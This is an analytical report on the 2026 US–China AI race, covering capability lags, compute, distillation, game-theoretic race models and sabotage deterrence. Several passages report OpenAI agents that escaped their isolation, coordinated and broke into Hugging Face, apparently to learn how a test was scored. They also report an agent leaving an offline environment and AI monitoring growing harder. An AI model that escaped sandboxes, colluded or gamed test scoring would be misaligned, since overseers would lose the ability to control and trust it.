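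Z.ai's GLM-5.3, released in August, became the strongest open-weight model on Epoch's index of cybersecurity skills. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found it at least six months behind the best closed models, although it beat Mythos 5 on one test. Tom's Hardware later misreported Epoch's result as a gap in general intelligence, but the index covers only cybersecurity.

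*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the independent analyst scaling01 (2026), estimates that K3 was about a month and a half behind the US frontier on the Artificial Analysis index, which gives a lot of weight to short coding tasks and work by agents. On Epoch's index, preliminary results put K3 about five months behind. The second estimate is probably better for a debate about AGI, because Epoch's index includes more of the hard problems that distinguish the best models.

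All these figures are backward-looking, measuring the time since American models were as good as the best Chinese model is now. A government worried about being overtaken also wants to know how long China will take to reach the present American level. scaling01 extended past trends and estimated that Chinese developers would match Mythos Preview eight to eleven months after Anthropic announced it. The forward-looking gap is longer than the backward-looking one if the leader has recently made a big jump, as Anthropic had.

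In September, after meeting Xi in Washington, President Trump said the United States was leading by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", and that some people said two years. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports no method behind the claim. No public test of a leading Chinese model in 2026 found a gap that large, but a forward-looking estimate could come close. For example, if the first Chinese model to match Mythos Preview arrives in mid-2027, China will have taken about fourteen months to catch up to it.

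A lag in months also depends on how fast the leader is moving, so a shorter lag doesn't necessarily mean that the follower is closer in ability. Epoch AI reported in May that the best open-weight models, which were mostly Chinese, had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on its index. According to Epoch AI, the frontier had advanced by 14 points a year from late 2024. At that rate, gaining 8 points would take about seven months, but the leaders had apparently done it in about four.

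### Models that outsiders cannot test

Comparisons usually use release dates, but a company may have been using a model for months before releasing it. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. When Moonshot announced K3 in July, Anthropic's staff had been using a stronger model for nearly five months. In scaling01's view, K3 seemed to have caught up partly because American companies were holding back their strongest models, whose hacking and biological capabilities made release legally risky. American developers also spend longer on safety testing, which scaling01 thought could add another month to the true gap.

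Chinese companies can also hold models back, but they have less reason to because they compete for users by releasing good models early and cheaply. The American lead is therefore probably larger than a comparison of released models shows. CAISI can test some American models before release, so officials may know the size of the lead better than outside analysts do, though they would still have to guess what Chinese companies have not released.

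### Money, chips and training compute

The gap in inputs is much larger than any gap in scores. In her March 2026 paper for the Commission, Luong reports that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google invested at least $350 billion in 2025, while China's major cloud companies invested less than $40 billion, a ratio of almost nine to one. A footnote gives a Bank of America estimate of up to $98 billion for China, which would cut the ratio to under four to one, but that estimate appears to cover AI investment across the country, not only by cloud companies.

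Luong also cites a forecast that the four American companies would spend more than $400 billion in 2026 while Chinese spending stayed flat. The American figure was far too low, as by October the companies planned to spend a combined total of as much as $740 billion that year, according to figures in Fortune.

Luong compares the training compute of the largest known American and Chinese models of 2025. xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, about 33 times as many as the 1.5 × 10²⁵ Alibaba used to train Qwen3-Max. Epoch lists the same two numbers and marks both as speculative. Its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5, also speculative, is 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, only about four times as many as for Qwen3-Max. GPT-5 scored higher than Grok 4 on Epoch's index with about an eighth of the compute. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored about the same as Qwen3-Max with less than a third of the compute.

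The 33-to-one ratio greatly overstates the difference between typical leading models, and a tenfold gap in compute can produce a lag of only a few months. Total compute still matters, because a company with more chips can try more ideas and serve more customers.

The Commission's November 2026 report said the gap in computing power was still significant. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia's new Rubin chip can do roughly 17 to 25 times as many low-precision calculations per second as Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT, depending on the kind of work. Rubin has only twice the memory, but moves data in and out of it about five times as fast. Huawei can partly make up for this by linking many chips together, but that uses more electricity and makes a long training run harder to keep going.

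### What narrows the lead

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A Chinese developer opens accounts with an American company, often under false names, sends its model a huge number of questions, and trains its own model to give similar answers. The developer can also use the American model to grade its own model's work. Distillation is much cheaper than discovering how to produce good answers from scratch.

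Mahmood cites Anthropic's report of more than 16 million distillation exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September 2026 Anthropic had counted nearly 200 million such exchanges, which it attributed to developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. That month the FBI and two other US agencies also accused Chinese developers of aggressive distillation.

Mahmood argues that distillation may explain why China consistently stays a few months behind, since independent research would be unlikely to produce such a steady lag. But a lag that ranges from four to 14 months is not very steady. The yearly fall in the compute needed for a given capability could also produce such a lag. Moonshot attributes K3's gains to its own changes to the model's architecture. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) suggests that the simplest explanation for Z.ai's success is that the company is very good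 at its job.

The best evidence that distillation matters comes from attempts to stop it. Z.ai missed the planned November release of its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, partly because American safeguards had improved, according to an anonymous source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Z.ai did release a smaller model, GLM-5.4, that month. Distillation might also explain K3's uneven abilities, as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests, because a model trained this way will be strongest where its developer could collect plenty of good answers.

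Chinese laboratories also learn from one another's published work. DeepSeek popularised very large "mixture-of-experts" models among open developers. These models save compute by activating only a fraction of the network for each piece of text. Luong notes that the design is now standard at the frontier, so American companies also benefit from open publication, though they publish less than Chinese laboratories do.

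Chinese developers also use American chips that they cannot legally buy. They rent some in foreign data centres, and smugglers bring others into China. In December 2025 the US Justice Department said it had broken up a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of Nvidia chips. That is less than half a percent of even the lower estimate of Chinese investment, though nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Renting probably matters more. Moonshot prefers overseas providers for training, and a person familiar with the company told Reuters that capacity inside China could not replace them.

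### What widens it

A US rule that came into force on 19 November 2026 requires many overseas data centres to get a licence before renting large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. If Moonshot lost all its overseas access, it would expect the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more, and Kimi K4 might not appear until the middle of 2027. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) quotes Kyle Chan, who expects defences against distillation to have an effect sooner than limits on computing power, because they hinder the later stages of training, which developers use to update existing models. Limits on computing power affect the first and largest stage, and so the next generation of models.

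The lead could shrink again if Huawei's chips prove good enough. The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that 2027 would be critical in showing whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance.

American companies are also widening the lead by speeding up, if METR is right that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before. They also have more researchers. Qian reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions six years later. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian points out that extra electricity cannot make up for a shortage of chips.

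### How large a lead would be enough

If China is 18 months behind, the United States can spend several months on safety testing and still finish first, so it does not need the extra time a crash programme would gain. If China is two months behind, speeding up looks more urgent but is less likely to make AI safer. Many people hope the leader could slow down at the most dangerous stage to make its systems safe, but with a two-month lead, a three-month pause could put China in front.

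In a passage Qian quotes, Dario Amodei accepts this limit. He writes that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries, and that he wants that lead to be as large as possible. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Trump gave his estimate of a year or more as a reason not to slow down. If a long lead is a reason to keep going, just as a short one is a reason to hurry, no estimate of the lead could justify slowing down.

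Supporters of a national programme can reply that the country should lengthen a short lead now and use the extra months for safety later. This is coherent only if they say in advance how long a lead would be enough. The method also matters. Bringing American AGI forward by three months adds three months to the lead if China does not respond, but it also leaves three months less to prepare before the dangerous stage begins. Delaying China by three months, through chip controls or better defences against distillation, adds as much to the lead without reducing the time to prepare.

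A pause would also be safer if Chinese developers depend heavily on copying, because they would run out of things to copy soon after reaching the American level. DeepSeek's work on efficient models and K3's success in front-end coding suggest that Chinese developers could make some progress on their own. Benchmarks do not measure how fast they would advance without an American model to follow.

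## What racing does to safety

A developer that wants its AI to be safe has to spend time and computing power on testing, monitoring and repairs, so a rival that skips this work can get ahead. The pressure to skip it depends on how close the race is and how much each side fears the other winning. A small mathematical model from 2013 formalises this relationship.

### The precipice model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works as intended.

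Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between the teams. At e = 0, a team does not mind who wins. At e = 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader has a head start of D. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by choosing a level just below s − D. Its AI would then work with a probability of almost s − D, so overtaking is worth about that much to it. If the follower holds back, the leader wins, which is worth s(1 − e) to the follower. It therefore overtakes if

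s − D > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e.

So the leader can maintain a safety level of at most D/e, or complete safety if D/e is 1 or more. This matches the formula Armstrong and colleagues give for the top team.

| Head start (D) | Enmity (e) | Highest safety the leader can afford | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |

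With a head start of 0.1 and an enmity of 1, the follower would rather take almost any risk than lose. The leader has to cut its own safety to 0.1, the level at which the follower cannot overtake it even by taking no precautions. Cutting enmity to a fifth helps as much as making the head start five times as long. A policy that doubled both would leave the leader's safety level unchanged. For example, a head start of 0.1 with an enmity of 0.4 allows a safety level of 0.25, and so does a head start of 0.2 with an enmity of 0.8.

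High enmity between governments is easy to imagine. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". They fear that officials could accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were falling behind.

D is the head start divided by the time full precautions would take. A seven-month lead gives a D of 0.5 if full precautions would take 14 months, but only 0.1 if they would take 70. Nobody knows how long full precautions would take for AGI, which is one reason the arguments over how many months China is behind settle so little about safety.

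### More rivals and better information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average chance of disaster when teams' capabilities vary at random between 0 and some maximum, µ. When µ is high, capability matters a lot and cutting corners gains a team little. They compare three situations: no team knows any team's capability, including its own; each team knows only its own; and every team knows every team's. With µ = 2 and e = 1, their formulas give these results.

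| Number of teams | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Extra teams make the race more dangerous when all teams know each other's capabilities, because the best two of five teams are usually closer in capability than the teams in a two-team race. Extra teams don't add to the danger when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, because only weak teams then cut corners, and a weak team seldom beats many rivals.

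The modellers were surprised to find that giving teams more information can make disaster more likely. A team that doesn't know where it stands gains little by cutting corners, because it may already be winning or be too far behind to catch up. If it knows that a rival is level with it, it has more reason to cut corners, since a small cut could decide the race. But information can also help. With two teams, µ = 0.5 and an enmity of only 0.2, the chance of disaster is 72% if each team knows only its own capability and 35% if each also knows the other's. At such low enmity, a leader that can see it has even a modest head start knows that the follower will not gamble to overtake it.

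Whether Washington and Beijing would be safer knowing more about each other's progress therefore depends on how hostile they are. Armstrong and colleagues also note that the secrecy that calms a hostile race makes it harder to build the trust that would end it.

In the model, all teams are equally hostile, each knows exactly how safe its AI will be, and they settle immediately into an equilibrium. The model leaves out that real developers build one system after another and can learn from failures that fall short of disaster. It also leaves out that some safety work improves the product, because customers want software that follows instructions. The model's percentages are therefore useless as forecasts. The direction of each effect is more believable, though it still depends on the assumption that the first AI decides everything.

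Newer models treat the racers as states. RAND's 2025 model is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither raced. Much of the recent debate is about whether the prisoner's dilemma is the right model for the race.

### Against racing to AGI

In *Against racing to AGI* (July 2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is the wrong choice. They define racing as letting the goal of reaching AGI first drive most of what a country does about frontier AI. They appeal only to self-interest, so their argument should apply even to a government that cares only about its own citizens.

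Their opening premise is that racing makes several different catastrophes more likely, by which they mean events that kill at least 100 million people or are comparably bad. They list five:

- AGI with the wrong goals takes power from people.
- Someone uses obedient AGI to seize power.
- A country starts a war to stop a rival from getting AGI.
- One disruption after another wears society down until it collapses.
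- People hand more and more decisions to AI under competitive pressure, although each system does what its users ask.

Solving the alignment problem, getting AI to act as its developers and users intend, would by itself remove only the first of the five risks. Even small risks add up. If the five were independent and each had a 5% chance of occurring, the chance of at least one occurring would be about 23%.

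Nuclear war is a particular concern. Autonomous weapons might attack the systems that command a country's nuclear forces, and officers might rely on AI for decisions they have only minutes to make. A race would leave governments less time to negotiate limits on these uses of AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that weaker nuclear powers might be tempted to automate their launch decisions, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent.

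The next premise is that many of the remedies are social and cannot be hurried, because legislatures need time to debate and rivals need time to negotiate. Those racing also keep secrets from competitors, which keeps the same information from the public that is supposed to hold them to account. Better AI may help people deliberate, but it will not produce a treaty between Washington and Beijing by itself.

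Racing also harms technical safety research, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue, using a model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. A developer has a "safety range", the highest level of capability it can handle safely, and a "capability frontier", the level it has reached. Researchers test AI systems to find out how close the frontier is to the edge of the range. When the frontier gets too close, the developer has to stop, but a developer that feels unable to stop because of the race gains little from the warning.

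Racing also shortens the time available for research at each level of capability. Suppose a generation of models normally lasts 12 months before a stronger one replaces it. If racing halves that, researchers lose six months of study per generation, or two and a half years over five generations.

Supporters of racing reasonably reply that researchers cannot study dangerous models before they exist, and that stronger models can do safety research themselves. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) forecasts that models will soon do most of the company's security work, including defending against other models. But AI helps with safety only if developers give it that work, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect racers to put most of their human and AI labour into getting ahead.

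They also argue that winning may not bring dominance, because AI progress may be continuous and rivals may steal the technology. They add that a rival's decision to race is not fixed, since a country that starts racing may lead others to conclude, wrongly, that mutual restraint was never possible.

They summarise the argument by adjusting the payoffs to each country. Only the order of the numbers matters, not their size.

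| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters' view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the risks of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting that the winner dominates | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After adding the benefits of alternatives such as cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

In the supporters' view, racing is the better choice whether the rival holds back (a payoff of 4 against 3) or races (2 against 0). In the last row, racing is better only if the rival also races, which makes the game a trust dilemma.

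Counting the risks of a race lowers the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1, but 1 is still higher than 0. By the paper's own numbers, then, its safety argument gives a country no reason to hold back. The conclusion depends on the doubts about dominance and the benefits of cooperation, which a supporter of racing can more easily dispute.

The safety argument would be decisive if a race between the two countries were worse than letting the rival win. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise this possibility, since human extinction may be far worse than foreign domination, but leave it out of their payoffs. Even then, the comparison should count only the danger that a second racer adds, because a rival racing alone could also lose control. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival were certain to race, which is a large gap because many people in Washington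 believe the US is in that situation.

### Spending a lead on safety

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known safety argument for racing in 2024. He wrote that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", because the leader could "cash in" part of that lead for extra alignment work at the most dangerous stage. The precipice model partly supports his argument. With enmity at 1, raising the head start from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts the chance of disaster from 90% to 50%.

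Whether a lead gives a developer more time for safety depends on how the developer gained it. Suppose a developer is six months ahead, but gained three of those months by skipping tests. If it now runs the tests, its lead shrinks to three months, which is what it would have had anyway. Skipping safety work therefore cannot create extra time for safety, whereas chip controls or better protection against theft can.

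The leader must also be willing to give up some of its lead to work on safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* objects that Aschenbrenner assumed Washington would treat safety as an important goal, whereas the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned. A government that has just won a race by trying to save every month may also find it hard to accept a delay of several months.

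Anthropic has written a version of Aschenbrenner's idea into its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It promises to delay development and deployment as needed if it has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would continue only if it had a strong argument that it had contained the risk of catastrophe, or if it no longer believed its lead was significant. Its working test for "highly capable" is whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one.

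The promise depends on evidence about competitors, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether the condition applies. Companies hide their strongest models from one another, so a leader could be comfortably ahead without knowing it had time to spare.

### Stopping a careless developer from winning

A developer can also argue that if it slows down, someone worse will win. Anthropic, for example, argues that if careful companies paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research at the frontier. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

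The argument is valid, but whether it favours racing depends on the numbers. Suppose a careful developer would produce a safe AI 80% of the time and a careless one 40% of the time, and the two are equally likely to win. The chance of a safe outcome is then 60%. The careful developer could cut some precautions to improve its odds of winning.

| What happens | Careful developer's safety | Its chance of winning | Careless developer's safety | Chance of a safe outcome |
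|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody cuts precautions | 80% | 50% | 40% | 60% |
| The careful developer makes a small cut | 70% | 75% | 40% | 62.5% |
| It makes a larger cut for the same gain | 60% | 75% | 40% | 55% |
| It makes a small cut and the careless one responds | 70% | 50% | 20% | 45% |

The small cut in precautions is worthwhile only if the rival does not react. If the careless developer drops more of its own precautions and restores even odds, everyone is worse off than before. A developer considering this argument should also distrust its own judgement, because its competitors probably think of themselves as the careful ones.

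### What the companies did in 2026

Anthropic's original policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced this commitment with the conditional promises about competitors, a list of non-binding safety goals, and regular public risk reports.

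Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, its tests had not clearly shown when a model crossed a dangerous threshold. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests on biological weapons, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high. Second, governments had moved slowly and now prioritised competitiveness and growth. Third, one company might be unable to provide some of the safeguards that stronger models would need, such as security against the most capable foreign intelligence services.

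Racing explains only part of this, since better tests would be hard to devise even without competitors. But the policy cites a "collective action problem", and an executive told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which it paused while careless rivals went ahead, had not yet arisen, so the expectation of a race was enough to weaken its promise.

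The old policy also shows that competition can raise standards. Within months of its publication, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks, and Anthropic credits the policy with pushing its staff to build better safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. These measures were affordable, but Anthropic expects the next ones to cost much more, so companies will presumably be slower to copy one another.

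In July, OpenAI agents that were taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

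The break-in is strong evidence that a leading developer could not fully control its systems. It is much weaker evidence about the effects of racing, because METR examined how the agents behaved, not whether competition had made OpenAI careless. OpenAI later said that its monitoring had not covered every run in which models used tools. A less hurried developer might have closed that gap, but it might also have overlooked it.

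OpenAI then slowed down. In August it disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which models learn by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. OpenAI wrote that the new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. The precipice model assumes that safety work slows development, and OpenAI's figure is an estimate of part of that burden.

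In late September, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models after an AI agent system got out of a supposedly offline environment and reached an outside chatbot, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. Training resumed on 1 October without internet access, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. By November, OpenAI had also held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and begun to require a written safety case, an evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough. OpenAI accepts in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that these requirements slow its releases.

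These pauses count against the strongest version of the race argument, which holds that no company can risk stopping alone. But the two together lasted less than a month, and OpenAI began them only after its systems had caused trouble. They do not show that a company would stop for a year because of a danger it had only predicted.

Longer delays may become necessary if oversight gets harder. Developers often use one AI system to monitor another's actions and written reasoning. In December the UK's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening. The underlying study, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that some were weakening faster than the researchers had expected. If developers need more time to make each new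 generation safe, a lead of the same length provides less safety than it used to.

### China or the company next door

Most of the direct pressure on safety in 2026 comes from rivalry between companies. Anthropic's announcement of its new policy does not mention China. According to Semafor, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no single company could slow development without regulation. An American laboratory's nearest competitor is usually another American laboratory. If OpenAI paused for two weeks, a Chinese developer several months behind would have little chance of taking the lead, but OpenAI could easily lose customers or researchers.

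China matters more to government policy than to what the companies do. Regulation could let American companies slow down together, so that none lost ground to another. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that critics of regulation, including the Trump administration, answer that America would lose ground to its competitors abroad. On this account, companies create most of the pressure to race, and fear of China blocks regulation, the most obvious way to relieve that pressure.

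A national programme that absorbed the American laboratories would remove much of the rivalry between them. It would also turn a commercial contest into one between two governments, which are likely to be more hostile to each other than OpenAI and Anthropic are. In the precipice model, when all teams know each other's capability and µ is no greater than e, the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)), where n is the number of teams and e is their enmity. Five teams with an enmity of 0.5 then face the same risk as two teams with an enmity of 1. Merging the laboratories would make the race safer only if any increase in hostility with China was too small to cancel the gain from having fewer teams.

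## How a rival might respond to a national programme

In the precipice model, a team that falls behind can only cut its own precautions, but a government can also steal the leader's work, sabotage its computers or bomb its data centres. If Congress announced a programme to reach AGI before China, Chinese leaders would decide how much of this to risk based mainly on what they thought the programme could achieve.

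### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman argue that racing is extremely dangerous if the usual argument for it is right. They assume that ASI would give its first owner a decisive advantage, even over a nuclear-armed rival, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first.

If Chinese leaders believed that ASI would be decisive and saw an American programme getting close to it, they would face what AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025), an article adapted from the paper, calls "a stark choice" between permanent subordination and military action. An all-out nuclear attack would be suicidal, but a limited attack might not be. China could use cyberattacks, conventional missiles or perhaps even a small nuclear weapon against data centres and chip factories, and gamble that Washington would not start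 a full nuclear war in reply. It would have to act before the ASI was ready, because on these assumptions nothing could deter the United States afterwards.

Nuclear powers have long treated their ability to retaliate as the basis of stability. In 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to aim for forces that could survive a first strike, so that neither side would gain by launching one. According to Katzke and Futerman, Chinese strategists also want both sides to remain vulnerable, although China has far fewer warheads than the United States. ASI that could find and disable those warheads would take away China's ability to retaliate.

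There is little evidence about what governments would do. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about a race to ASI in which the runners-up regularly ended up in direct military conflict. But the players were not risking real cities, so they may have been bolder than real leaders would be.

China could also try to keep up by stealing the programme's research and weights, much as the Soviet Union stole research on the atomic bomb. American taxpayers would then pay for much of China's progress. If security was good enough to prevent theft, China would lose its least violent way of keeping up and have more reason to attack. Strict security would probably also concentrate the work at a few sites, which would make the programme easier to destroy.

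Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid a serious risk of war, and they reject all three. First, China might not realise what ASI could do, but then it would not be racing to build it, and the United States would have no rival to beat. Second, the programme might stay secret, but its electricity use, its chip orders and the movements of well-known researchers would reveal it. Third, China might expect to win, but then the race would be so close that neither side could spare time for safety.

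One reader replying to the paper doubted that secrecy was so difficult, because a government could put a data centre inside a steelworks that already uses a lot of power. That might work for Beijing, but it is hard to imagine it working for a programme that Congress has debated and funded in public.

War is one of the three dangers the paper describes. The second is loss of control, which is worse on these assumptions because nobody could stop an ASI that could defeat every army. The third is concentration of power at home, since the few people in charge of the ASI would have the same advantage over Congress and the courts as over China.

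### Two games with different answers

A supporter of racing can accept all of this and still think that holding back is worse. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States is about to build ASI and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build ASI instead, which it considers as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about survival will go ahead.

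The example leaves out the danger of war. If going ahead also carried an independent 15% chance of a catastrophic war, the total risk would be 23.5% (1 − 0.9 × 0.85), and holding back would be safer. Even without the risk of war, holding back would be safer if an agreement cut the chance of China building ASI to 5%.

In general, the right choice for a country depends on what its rival will do. RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon) models the race as a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman think it is a trust dilemma, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reached the same conclusion after taking the benefits of cooperation into account. The two games can differ in a single payoff. The table shows how good each outcome is for one country, and its rival faces the same choices.

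| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **The country holds back** | 4 | 0 |
| **The country races** | 3 in a trust dilemma, 5 in a prisoner's dilemma | 2 |

In the trust dilemma, a country that expects its rival to hold back should do the same, because 4 is better than 3. If it expects the rival to race, it should race too, because 2 is better than 0. Usually it will be unsure. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, then holding back is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p). The country should hold back if

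4p > 3p + 2(1 − p), which simplifies to p > 2/3.

So at 60% confidence in the rival it should race, and at 80% it should hold back.

The more dangerous a joint race is, the less confidence a country needs in its rival's restraint. If a joint race is worth 1 instead of 2, the country needs only 50% confidence. Katzke and Futerman use more extreme numbers, assigning 10 to joint restraint, 2 to racing alone, 1 to a joint race and 0 to holding back alone. (Their printed table appears to swap the 2 and the 0.) With those numbers, a country should hold back if it is more than about 11% confident that its rival will too, so they think inspectors would not need to catch every violation. But the numbers are illustrative, and a government that feared a race less would want much stronger evidence.

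If racing alone is worth 5, the condition becomes 4p > 5p + 2(1 − p), or p > 2, which is impossible because a probability cannot exceed 1. The country should therefore race even if it is certain that its rival will hold back. Both countries reason the same way and end up with 2 each, although they would have had 4 each if both had held back.

Some replies to *The Manhattan Trap* object that leaders might prefer to win even if citizens of both countries would be better off under joint restraint. Another reply suggests that commercial pressure at home could turn a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman value winning alone below joint restraint because they think the winner might start a war, lose control of its ASI or lose its democracy. A president who thought these dangers small could easily rank victory above joint restraint. So the disagreement is mostly about how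 dangerous ASI is, which game theory cannot settle. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) finds that cooperation becomes a possible result when he adds shared dangers such as misuse and misalignment to a model of the race.

A single government that prefers winning alone to joint restraint is enough to start a race, which makes the objection stronger than it looks. If Chinese leaders rate winning alone at 5, they will race whatever Washington does. American leaders who would have preferred joint restraint should then race as well, since they rate a race between both countries at 2 and holding back while China races at 0.

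However, a government gains from cheating on an agreement only if the other side doesn't notice. Suppose each side promises to hold back as long as it sees the other doing the same. Cheating has a payoff of 5 if the other side doesn't notice and 2 if it notices and joins the race. If the chance of detection is above one third, the average payoff from cheating is less than the 4 each side gets from mutual restraint, so restraint is better even for a government that strongly wants to win.

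### A threat to sabotage the leader

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) also oppose a Manhattan Project for AGI, but they expect threats to play a larger part in preventing one. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. Eric Schmidt had been warning about Chinese AI since 2017, and Alexandr Wang was running Scale AI at the time, which supplies training data and does business with the Pentagon. It is hard to argue that Schmidt and Wang take competition with China lightly.

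Their main objection is that a crash programme would work only if rivals accepted lasting inferiority, or the danger of a runaway ASI, without trying to stop it. They expect rivals to interfere, and they call the resulting stand-off mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). Any state that made a bid for dominance through AI would have to assume that others would wreck the project before it was finished. A state could escalate in steps:

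1. spy on the project to learn how far it has got;
2. sabotage it secretly, for example by corrupting a training run;
3. attack its computers openly with cyberweapons;
4. strike its data centres physically;
5. threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI.

The name recalls mutual assured destruction, but nuclear deterrence depends on the threat of retaliation after an attack, whereas a state that sabotages an AI project is trying to prevent the project from succeeding. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares this with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. It adds that the likelihood of losing its project may deter a government even if it would never find out who was responsible.

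Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to make this stand-off safer by discussing which projects they would attack, agreeing on the steps of escalation and letting each other inspect data centres. They also advise against fortifying AI projects, since a rival could see that as preparation for a bid for dominance. A national programme would do nearly the opposite. Its supporters value it partly because the government could protect the weights and the buildings better than companies can.

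*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares several possible futures. It rates the risk of war as high under both an American national project and mutual threats of sabotage (MAIM), and as medium if private companies continue with little government involvement. These ratings are the judgements of two researchers who favour an international halt, but the ratings suggest that MAIM would be a poor choice for anyone mainly worried about war.

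### Would the threat work?

Critics of MAIM agree that states would want to interfere with a rival's ASI project, but doubt that threats to do so would produce a stable peace.

A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, ask which small step would prompt China to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja propose the start of an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AI systems does AI research entirely by itself. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that this is about the latest point at which anyone could react, especially if ASI followed within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja think ASI would take months or years to follow, which would leave time for sabotage.

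Events in 2026 support the critics on this point. AI has sped up research at Anthropic, but people still direct the work, so the company has not crossed the line as Hendrycks and Khoja define it. It might get much closer by handing tasks to AI one at a time, and no single handover would look like a reason for war.

Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a red line need not be exact. American generals have suggested that they might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They have not said how devastating the attack would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. But a grid failure would be obvious to everyone, whereas a government might not know that a rival's research had just become fully automated.

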